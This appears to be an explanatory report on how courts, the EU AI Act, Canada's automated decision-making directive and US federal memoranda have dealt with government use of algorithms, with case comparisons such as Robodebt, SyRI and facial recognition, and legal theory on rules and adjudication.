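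Under the EU AI Act, people affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it, even if an official made the final decision. Authorities must also tell people when a high-risk system was used, even if it only assisted. These provisions omit the word "solely", which created a loophole in the French law of 1978 and the GDPR.

The EU AI Act also lets a supplier decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list is harmless, if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a person's assessment. This exemption does not cover software that profiles individuals, which would probably include the French family-benefits fund's risk-scoring system.

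### The duties that moved to 2027

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were delayed. Companies and authorities were waiting for overdue technical standards that would turn phrases like "human oversight" into procedures. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) names slow work on standards and guidance as the main cause of the delay.

The European Commission published its proposed amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 and the Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). The member states approved it on 29 June. The text appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues warned in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) that organisations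 would have to revisit their compliance plans.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The postponed areas include education and law enforcement (National Law Review). The rest of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

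A court may have to decide whether the right to an explanation already applies. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a claimant could argue that it does. An authority would reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that no system is high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

The same amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also bans supplying or using AI to create sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban on these "nudification" tools during negotiations on the Commission's draft. It took effect on 2 December 2026, barely a year after the Commission had proposed the amendment. Few of the court cases over government software moved faster. But the legislators already had a bill in progress, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the tools. Rules on how a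 welfare office may score its claimants have many opponents, including the governments that vote on them.

Public authorities have even longer to bring systems already in use into line. The 2024 Act gave them until 2 August 2030, unless they significantly changed a system's design earlier. The French family-benefits fund introduced its current model in January 2026. If that model counts as high-risk, the fund may have more than four years before most of the duties apply. The organisations that sued the fund in October 2024 have waited a long time for a ruling, but should still get one well before 2030.

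National regulators do most of the enforcement. They take complaints from the public and can demand documents. Member states had to appoint them by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Each state decides whether its regulators may fine public authorities. Where they may not, a ministry that skips its assessment risks an order to comply, embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Regulators can also be slow, as the CNIL was in Nice.

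### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board, the Canadian cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019. Officials started drafting it in October 2017, and new systems had to comply from 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive took only two and a half years to go from first draft to binding rule, partly because Parliament did not have to vote on it.

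The directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" when a department decides something that affects a person's rights or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if the software only gives an officer a score or summary before the officer decides. The directive covered generative AI without an amendment because officials had defined the software by what it does. The phrase "weapons or devices", which French judges wrote in 1949, could likewise cover new technology without being rewritten.

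Before using such a system, a department fills in an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The risk questions cover topics such as who the clients are, whether the algorithm changes as people use it, how long the effects of a decision last and where the data comes from. The answers can add up to 169 points, including 55 for the data and 52 for the effects. The percentage of the 169 points that a system scores determines which of four levels it is in.

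A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points available for precautions deducts 15 per cent from its risk score.

Suppose a department wants software to sort disability claims, and its answers come to 95 risk points. That is 56 per cent of the maximum, which puts the software at Level III. If the department earns 62 points for precautions, just over 80 per cent of those available, the risk score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. With 61 points, the score would not fall and the software would stay at Level III.

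The difference matters to claimants. The table shows the main requirements as of the 2023 revision, based on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the Government of Canada's (2025) guidance on peer review.

| Level | Share of risk points | Who may decide | Experts who must review the system | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little impact | Up to 25% | Software alone | None | Nobody in particular |
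| II, moderate | 26–50% | Software alone | At least one | Nobody in particular |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two | The Treasury Board |

In the example, one point for precautions determines whether the department may let software refuse a disability claim with no one involved. Any scoring system has a threshold where one point changes the result, but this one falls where the result matters most, and the department that wants the software does the scoring.

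The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is strict for questions about precautions, since a department that does not know gets no credit, but lenient for questions about risk. A department that buys a language model and cannot find out what data went into it may get a lower risk score than one that knows the data is poor. Italian judges, by contrast, held that a procedure nobody could explain was unlawful for that reason alone.

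Other duties help people who want to challenge a decision. From Level II, the department must tell people in plain language that it uses the software. At the higher levels, when it refuses someone a benefit, it must explain why and tell them how to appeal. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to examine and test the software, including for court proceedings, and to let outside experts do so. Disabled residents of Idaho spent years in court over this kind of information.

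The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that scoring can create risks if officials misread the results or have too little guidance. It mentions the veterans' department's assessment of software that supports decisions on disability benefits. In an interview reported in its *AI Governance on the Ground*, people who know the process said assessments were better when lawyers and subject specialists took part. IT departments had often written the early ones on their own.

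### Who is outside the directive

About 97 federal institutions must follow the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it, and so are the armed forces. The directive doesn't cover systems used for national security, though the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they can. A department can ask a central board for an exception.

Canada's directive exempts systems that departments acquired before April 2020 until someone significantly modifies them, which gives departments an incentive to leave bad systems unchanged. It also exempts software that only carries out a calculation or a clear rule set by law. Australia's Robodebt would have been hard to classify under that test, because its software did simple arithmetic but used a formula that was not the one in the statute.

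The government has revised the directive three times, in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. The 2023 changes added duties on bias testing and peer review, and the 2025 changes strengthened the responsibility of senior officials. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply with the latest version, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from the software company Button. Each revision took about as long as a well-funded lawsuit, but applied to every covered department at once.

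### Whether Canadian departments complied

At first, only the Treasury Board itself had published an assessment, the Globe and Mail found. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeats this finding and adds that the defence department had failed to complete one. By April 2024, five years after the launch, 18 assessments had been published, according to Western News (2024). Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department.

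Until recently nobody outside the government could tell how many there should have been. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presented it as a way to show Canadians where and how the government uses AI (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 21.4 per cent of the systems, or about 88, use personal information.

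Fewer than 70 assessments are probably missing, because departments have had time to publish more since April 2024 and some of the 88 systems probably have no part in decisions about individuals. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that departments have been slow. The consequences for them are mild. The Treasury Board may take whatever measures it finds appropriate, so ministers would be disciplining their own departments.

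The register lists more systems than the directive covers. It includes a tax agency system that analyses billions of records to detect fraudulent transactions, and a border agency tool that uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Officials assembled this early version partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access requests, so systems that nobody had asked about may be missing. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it.

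Das and colleagues also complain that few entries describe how staff learn to use a system or what they should do when it makes a mistake. According to its entry, software that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers will deliver results "when certain criteria are met". A refused applicant could learn from this that the software exists, but not whether it had a part in her refusal or how to contest the decision. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Scassa treats the published list as a starting point for consultation and points out that the Netherlands has a national register that includes municipalities.

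### The directive in the Federal Court

The Federal Court reviews decisions by Canada's federal authorities. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 case about a refused work permit, the applicant objected that the immigration department's Chinook software had shaped the decision. The judge replied that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had helped assemble the material, but held that the validity of the refusal depended on whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI.

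If other judges take this approach, a department would not lose merely because it skipped its questionnaire. The claimant would still have to show that the decision was unreasonable or the procedure unfair. Canadian courts do not treat a government policy as law, though they may hold an authority to a procedure it has clearly promised in public. A department's duty to notify and explain looks like such a promise. A claimant would find it harder to rely on the questionnaire, because the department fills it in for its own purposes.

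### An American memorandum that lasted a year

In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered federal agencies to test and monitor AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply or stop using it. President Trump took office in January 2025 and ordered a revision. OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, and it also replaced a companion memorandum on buying AI. Congress did not have to vote on either change.

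The revised memorandum kept much of the earlier content. Agencies must still take minimum precautions with what it now calls "high-impact" AI, and must stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists the precautions, which include human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI systems and explain any waiver they grant themselves. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, and the new memorandum kept the post. But according to MeriTalk, the government now wants these officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", which fits poorly with their job of checking whether AI is safe to use.

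The replacement memorandum also gave agencies another year to document their precautions. An agency that had ignored the first deadline faced no consequences before it was given a second.

Justin Fox screened humanities grants with ChatGPT in the weeks before the change, when the 2024 memorandum still formally applied to federal agencies. The memorandum would have been little help to the scholars who sued, because OMB normally includes a clause in such documents to prevent outsiders from enforcing them in court.

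Canada's directive is also an executive rule, and it has lasted since 2019. It has not been tested by a change of governing party, because the Liberal Party was in government when ministers adopted it and for all three revisions.

The rules differ a great deal in how soon they reach software that an authority is already running.

| Rule | First draft or proposal | Binds new systems from | Binds systems already in use from |
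|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | August 2030, for public authorities |
| Canada's directive | October 2017 | April 2020 | The date of any significant change |
| US memorandum of 2024 | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2024, but replaced in April 2025 |

Robodebt, the Dutch childcare model and the French benefit scores each ran for years before a court or regulator acted. Only the American memorandum would have covered systems like these promptly, and it stayed in force for just four months after the deadline it set.

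### Would written rules have caught the Dutch risk model?

The Dutch tax office's childcare model is the best argument for rules written in advance, because it discriminated by nationality for years without coming before a judge. The AI Act would have required the office to record, before using the model, which groups it was likely to affect and how. Journalists and associations could have learned from the public database that the model existed.

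Whether the duty would have applied is less certain. The Act's high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. The tax office could have argued that its model only chose whose papers to check. Judges would have to decide, perhaps after waiting years for an answer from the EU's Court of Justice. Italian legislators had an easier task when they wrote principles for algorithms into their contracts code, because judges had already tested those principles on the teacher transfers.

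An assessment would not necessarily have stopped the office either. Its staff thought nationality was useful information, so they might have recorded it as a justified criterion and carried on. In Canada they would not have had to record a justification, because the tax agency is exempt from the directive.

A written duty to check makes it easier to win a case afterwards. Edward Bridges won his equality argument in 2020 because Parliament had already imposed such a duty on public bodies. From December 2027, a claimant in the EU could similarly use a missing or careless assessment, if she knows the authority is using the system.

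## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases on the four measures, in order of ruling date. Times run from claim to ruling unless the entry gives another starting point. A dash means the point is unclear or did not arise.

| Case | Time to the ruling | Whom it reached | Did the rule spread? | Did the authority comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and electric light, Deville, 1902 | 3 years 10 months | One town and its gas company | To trams by 1910 | — |
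| Munitions depot, Saint-Denis, 1919 | 2 years 4 months | One industrialist | To police guns in 1949 | — |
| Driving certificate, France, 1919 | 5 years 7 months | Every driver | To the 1921 highway code | The state won |
| Police gunfire, Paris, 1949 | 2 years 6 months | One family | To later police weapons | — |
| Regional gas prices, US, 1968 | Over 7 years from the start of the proceeding | Producers in one region | To four other proceedings | The agency won |
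| Telephone tapping, Malone, 1984 | 5 years in Strasbourg | Every caller, through a statute | To police cameras | Yes, but kept most of the practice |
| Police DNA records, 2008 | Nearly 8 years from arrest | People without convictions | — | After almost 5 years |
| Home care budgets, Idaho, 2014 | 2 years | Recipients in one state | No clear sign | Still no fair system, say the claimants |
| Nitrogen software, Netherlands, 2017 | — | Opponents of permits | To home valuations in 2018 | — |
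| Robodebt tribunal decisions, from 2017 | — | One person each | No | For that debt only |
| Home care hours, Arkansas, 2018 | 16 months | About 8,000 people | — | Brought the algorithm back under a new rule |
| Teachers' posts, Italy, 2019 | 3 years 3 months | The claimants | To later rulings and legislation | Corrected the posts in 2018 |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands, 2019 | 8 years to drop the strict rule | Parents with missing receipts | Yes, as the strict rule had | Yes, and parents could reopen cases |
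| Robodebt, Amato, 2019 | — | One woman, then everyone with an averaged debt | Through the government's concession | Yes |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | About 2 years | Everyone in the data | Not binding elsewhere | Yes |
| University rankings, France, 2020 | 14 months from the first judgment | Every university | — | Only partly by 2026 |
| Police drones, Paris, 2020 | 16 days | Lockdown flights | To demonstrations, 7 months later | Blurred the pictures and flew again |
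| Facial recognition, Cardiff, 2020 | Under 3 years from the first scan | One police force | To London's policy in 2024 | — |
| Video contract, Marseille, 2023 | 3 years 4 months | Nobody | No | The city won |
| Briefcam, Moirans, 2025 | 3 years 5 months | One town | Not binding elsewhere | — |
| Parking software, Nice, 2026 | 6 months | One city, though the reasoning covers others | Too early to tell | No order to obey |
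| Facial recognition, London, 2026 | 1 year 11 months | Nobody | Too early to tell | The police won |
| Anti-piracy warnings, France, 2026 | 6 years 8 months | Internet subscribers | Too early to tell | Not fully by September 2026 |
| Residence permit website, France, 2026 | — | Every applicant | Too early to tell | Deadline passed in November 2026 |
| Humanities grants, US, 2026 | 1 year | More than 1,400 grantees | Too early to tell | Partly |
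| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Months | One company | Courts disagree | — |
| Benefit scores, France | Over 2 years, no ruling yet | — | — | — |

### Which harms reached a court

Most claimants had lost something they could see, such as a benefit, a grant or a job near home. People rarely sued over being selected for a check, because they did not know how officials had selected them. Nobody took the Dutch childcare risk model to court, and James Malone learned that his telephone had been tapped only because a policeman's notebook came up at his trial.

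Organisations were decisive in most of the software cases. Gilda hired engineers to read the teachers' program, and Victoria Legal Aid kept Deanna Amato's case going after the department cancelled her debt. La Quadrature du Net took part in five of the eight French software disputes in the table. Its work has given French judges many more cases about street cameras than about benefit offices, although losing a benefit can hurt a family far more than walking past a camera.

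The rules that spread furthest came from high courts, and later judges could apply them without understanding how the software worked. The Strasbourg court asked whether clear public rules on surveillance existed, and the Consiglio di Stato asked whether the ministry could explain its software. A judge can ask the same questions about any program. But bad rules also spread this way, and Dutch district courts followed the strict childcare rule because it came from a high court.

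Quick rulings tended to be narrow. The Paris drone order took sixteen days and did not cover flights over demonstrations. But the opponents of SyRI and the humanities scholars won broad orders within two years, because they had challenged legislation or brought a claim for a whole class.

Authorities obeyed orders to stop more readily than orders to create something. The Dutch government abandoned SyRI, whereas Idaho has been working on a fair system since 2016. An authority can switch off a program in a day, and outsiders can often tell whether it has. Even so, the Paris police and the Arkansas health department both found a way to resume after being ordered to stop.

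### The wait in French courts

French administrative courts are getting claims faster than they can decide them. The Conseil d'État's *Activité juridictionnelle et consultative des juridictions administratives en 2025* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Court | New claims | Decisions | Pending at the end of the year | Average time for ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative tribunals | 334,706 | 283,136 | 290,345 | 1 year 4 months 15 days |
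| Administrative courts of appeal | 32,344 | 30,605 | 30,597 | 1 year |
| Conseil d'État | 10,809 | 10,693 | 5,075 | 11 months 11 days |

The tribunals, where most claims begin, decided 11 per cent more cases than in 2024 but received 20 per cent more. Their backlog grew by more than a fifth and would take a year and nine days to clear at last year's pace. The average time for ordinary cases, excluding urgent applications and cases with a legal deadline, fell by nine days. That average covers only finished cases, so it does not yet reflect the growth in the backlog.

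A claimant who goes through all three levels can expect to wait about three years and four months, plus the time it takes to file each appeal. The Moirans case took longer than that at the first level alone, about two and a half times the tribunals' average. The claim against the benefit scores went straight to the Conseil d'État and has already taken more than twice that court's average. Nice got its ruling in about half the average time.

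Software disputes are a tiny part of this workload. Cases about foreigners' rights make up 46 per cent of new claims in the tribunals. Urgent applications there rose by 30 per cent to 73,143. Didier-Roland Tabuteau, then vice-president of the Conseil d'État, named malfunctions in public offices as one cause of litigation. A website that fails to issue residence certificates probably adds to the caseload, since someone about to lose the right to stay has good reason to seek an urgent order.

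The tribunals and courts of appeal have 1,270 judges, so there were roughly 247 decisions per judge in the year. In the Conseil d'État's *Récit d'une année*, Tabuteau says the courts cannot meet the growing demand without more resources. They may use AI to save time, but their charter, adopted in December 2025, requires people to make the decisions.

### Disputes in which everything affects everything else

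In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asks which tasks are unsuitable for courts. People take part in a court case by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and Fuller argues that a court should not take on a task that makes this pointless.

One of Fuller's examples is a woman who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so the museums cannot argue about each painting separately. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. He thought courts could not set wages and prices, partly because they are too slow but more fundamentally because each possible price would affect different people, so a court could not settle whom to hear.

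The Federal Power Commission was too slow with gas prices mainly because it had thousands of separate accounts to examine, rather than because one price affected another. The Italian teachers' transfers fit Fuller's description better, because a teacher who gets a post in Bari takes it from someone else. The French benefit score also fits. If the fund gave single parents lower scores, other households would take their places at the top of the list.

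The Consiglio di Stato avoided the difficulty by not redistributing the posts. It asked whether the ministry could explain what it had done, and one group of teachers could argue that question fully. French judges could likewise forbid the use of a particular trait in the benefit score without choosing the weights for the other traits. But claimants may win this way without learning what they should have received.

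Fuller accepted that nearly every case has some effects beyond the two sides. If a court says a railway was negligent not to build an underpass at one crossing, the company may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and building them might kill more people than they save. He thought courts could cope if they treated precedents flexibly and revised them as unforeseen problems came up. The Conseil d'État did this when it changed its position on gas lighting.

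The Dutch childcare cases look simple by Fuller's standard, since a court could calculate one family's debt without affecting another's. The judges failed because they strictly applied an early precedent for eight years. Fuller's theory therefore explains why courts cannot redesign an allocation system better than it explains why they sometimes handle simple disputes badly. The theory has nonetheless been influential in England and North America, according to *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994).

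### Rules made from an untypical case

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2005) suggests this may be a weakness, because judges tend to believe that the case in front of them is more typical than it is, and then write a rule for all the others. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, adds that judges naturally want a result that seems fair to the parties, which can make the distortion worse.

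Holmes worried only about great cases and hard cases, which he said make bad law. Schauer suspects that ordinary cases have the same effect. The Dutch judges' account of their mistake supports him. They made their strict rule after seeing parents who could prove almost nothing, then applied it to parents with small gaps in their receipts.

*Bridges* may be another example. The Court of Appeal found in 2020 that scanning had a negligible effect on each passer-by, and six years later the High Court relied on that finding in a case involving far longer watchlists.

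Untypical cases can mislead legislators and regulators too. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases*, find that rules written in advance increasingly follow a notorious event, which may also be untypical. Dutch politicians became stricter about benefits after a scandal over fraud by Bulgarian gangs, just when the courts needed someone to question the strict rule.

Whether a case is typical also depends on who chooses it. In *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, Shahshahani uses a mathematical model to compare cases that arrive at random with cases that a litigant picks to promote her preferred rule. In the model, the litigant's cases produce better law, even if her preference is far from the ideal, as long as she has only modest influence over the choice. La Quadrature du Net has more than modest influence over French surveillance cases, but it often loses, and judges have rejected several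 of its arguments.

Claimants can choose which disputes to start, but governments can often prevent a court judgment by settling or not appealing. The Australian department appealed none of the hundreds of tribunal decisions it lost on income averaging, so no higher court could consider the question. The Metropolitan Police settled with Shaun Thompson over the policy that had applied when officers stopped him, and no court ruled on it.

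### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow treats the choice between rules and individual decisions as a question of cost. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, afterwards.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so rules are better when the same situation comes up often, and standards are better when situations are rare or vary widely. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives dry cleaning as an example. Many small shops dispose of the same chemicals, so telling them all what is allowed is cheaper than having each find out for itself.

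Suppose that writing a rule for a new kind of government software costs 500 units. Deciding a case costs 1 unit with the rule and 6 without it. The rule saves 5 units per case, so it pays for itself after 100 cases. If the technology changes and the rule becomes useless after 60 cases, the government has spent 560 units instead of the 360 it would have spent without the rule.

Courts can also arrive at a rule without doing the work of making one in advance. Suppose they decide the first ten cases separately, and the tenth judgment settles the question, which reduces the work of deciding each later case to 1 unit.

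| Number of cases | Rule written in advance | Every case decided separately | Precedent after ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 560 | 360 | 110 |
| 100 | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| 200 | 700 | 1,200 | 250 |

On these figures the precedent is by far the cheapest, which helps explain why judges could create so much of administrative law. But the table includes only the cost of deciding, not the harm the software does to people while courts wait for the tenth case, or to those who never sue. Kaplow points out that courts often take years to answer a question that lawyers had identified long before, and learn little in the meantime. He thinks commissioning a study would often be more efficient. The precedent also has to be good, and ten early cases may mislead judges, as the first childcare cases did.

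The example measures a rule's life by the number of cases it covers, whereas people usually measure a technology's life in years. Robodebt took money from 381,000 people. On the invented figures, a clear rule against averaging would have justified the effort of making it by the 100th debt, even if the department had changed its software soon afterward. The French benefits fund calculates more than 13 million scores a month. Rapid technical change is a weak reason to avoid rules for systems this large, but a better one when a single official tries out a chatbot or each town uses cameras for a different purpose.

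Lawmakers can also spend more on wording that will last. If a rule that does not depend on the technology costs 700 units, it breaks even after 140 cases and still applies when the software changes. Canada's directive, for example, defines software by what it does.

Kaplow mainly analyses how law guides people's behaviour. He notes that the analysis needs changes for decisions on benefits, though there too an agency can save money by settling a question for a whole class. He also sees an advantage in vague law where people might use a precise rule to commit fraud. The Dutch government made much the same argument to defend the secrecy of SyRI. The argument may justify hiding some fraud indicators from claimants, but a rule against judging people by their nationality restrains officials and doesn't help fraudsters.

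### Acting early or acting late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with his proposed remedies.

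Police facial recognition in Britain fits the dilemma closely. In 2020 the judges declined to consider future uses. By the time of the 2026 London ruling, the Metropolitan Police were scanning millions of faces a year, and a ban would have forced them to give up a system they credit with many arrests.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article about environmental and safety law, reports that experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. Governments have managed risks well when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with air pollution from new machines. They have had more difficulty when a technology's abilities are broad and ill-defined, or when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology.

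Much government software belongs in the easier group. Robodebt charged people money they did not owe, and courts already knew how to deal with false debts. Generative AI is closer to the harder group because officials can use the same chatbot to draft a letter or choose which grants to end, and nobody can list the uses in advance. But judges could still recognise the harm in the humanities case, where officials cancelled grants because of the views and groups they associated with the grants.

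One of the remedies Collingridge described was to keep other options open, so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. Losing the old option caused problems in Arkansas, where the federal regulator would not let the state return to nurses' judgment after a judge had blocked the algorithm. An authority that kept its previous procedure usable would find it easier to obey a court, and the judge would be less afraid to stop the software.

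### Can existing law deal with machine learning?

Legal scholars have argued for years about how much administrative law must change. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that American agencies could use machine learning within existing constitutional and administrative law. They reasoned that people still choose the algorithm's goal, and that an agency can explain that goal and how it tested the system.

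Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) examined how England's usual grounds of judicial review might apply to automated decisions. Rebecca Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), agreed that these grounds can be useful, but thought that the law must become more sophisticated to deal with opaque systems and large-scale errors. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), argued that agencies have their powers because of their expertise, and weaken their claim to those powers when they hand the work to software.

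The 2026 rulings give some support to each side of this debate. Judge McMahon needed no new doctrine to decide that the government was responsible for what ChatGPT produced, as Coglianese and Lehr might have expected. But they had in mind an agency that sets a clear goal and tests its system. Justin Fox did not define the term he asked ChatGPT about and knew nothing about the humanities, which is much closer to what Calo and Citron feared.

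Existing law seems weakest on two points. The first is what counts as a "decision". An Australian court refused to treat a computer-generated letter as one, while the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a credit score can be one. The second is the repeated error that Williams worried about, because a tribunal may apply the law correctly in every case it hears and still leave almost everyone else with an unlawful debt.

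### Repairs to case law

Urgent orders are the quickest remedy, and they work best when the authority plainly lacks a legal basis. They are much less useful when the dispute is about how the software works, because a judge who has only a few days must rely on the authority's account. In Nouméa, for example, the court assumed that the police would not use the drones' video analysis. Urgent decisions already account for about a quarter of all decisions in French tribunals, so making urgent orders easier to get would mean longer waits for everyone else unless the courts had more judges.

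Group claims let one case help more people. They helped the humanities grantees, who all wanted the same thing, and the Australians who shared a class action over Robodebt. But Fuller's problem arises again when members of the group compete with each other. If Idaho's new formula gives one disabled resident more hours, it may have to give another fewer. A judge can still tell the state to stop using an unlawful formula, but designing a good replacement requires someone with the time and authority to weigh those interests. French group claims are also subject to the limit that the Conseil d'État set in the case about police identity checks.

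Duties to disclose would probably have changed more of these cases than any other reform. In New York, the grantees learned how officials had chosen the grants only after the judge ordered the government to complete its record. French claimants have no equivalent power to question officials under oath, and those challenging the benefit scores had to argue without seeing the model's variables. Disclosure to claimants is not enough, though, because people have to know about a system before they can sue. The Dutch court imposed a stronger duty for the nitrogen software, requiring ministers to publish the data and assumptions without waiting for a request.

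Publishing code helps little if nobody can test it, and most claimants cannot pay for an expert. Gilda's engineers found files missing, and the judges in the SyRI case could not tell whether the system learned from data. A court could appoint its own expert. The Conseil d'État ordered a valuation for the gas company in Saint-Étienne in 1891, and the court in Idaho has appointed a special master. An expert with access to the French fund's data could test whether the score adds a bias of its own.

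Expert evidence helps only when it is relevant to the legal claim. In London the judges refused to admit calculations of how much of the city the police could cover, because the claim was about whether the policy was clear. A claim about proportionality or discrimination might have needed that evidence.

The easiest fix is to publish tribunal decisions. Australia's new tribunal must now publish those that settle an important point of law, but publication alone would not have forced the Australian department to stop averaging incomes. Parliament could go further and require a department that keeps losing on the same point either to appeal or to change its practice for everyone. The department might waste money appealing against poorly reasoned decisions, but each appeal would give a higher court a chance to settle the question.
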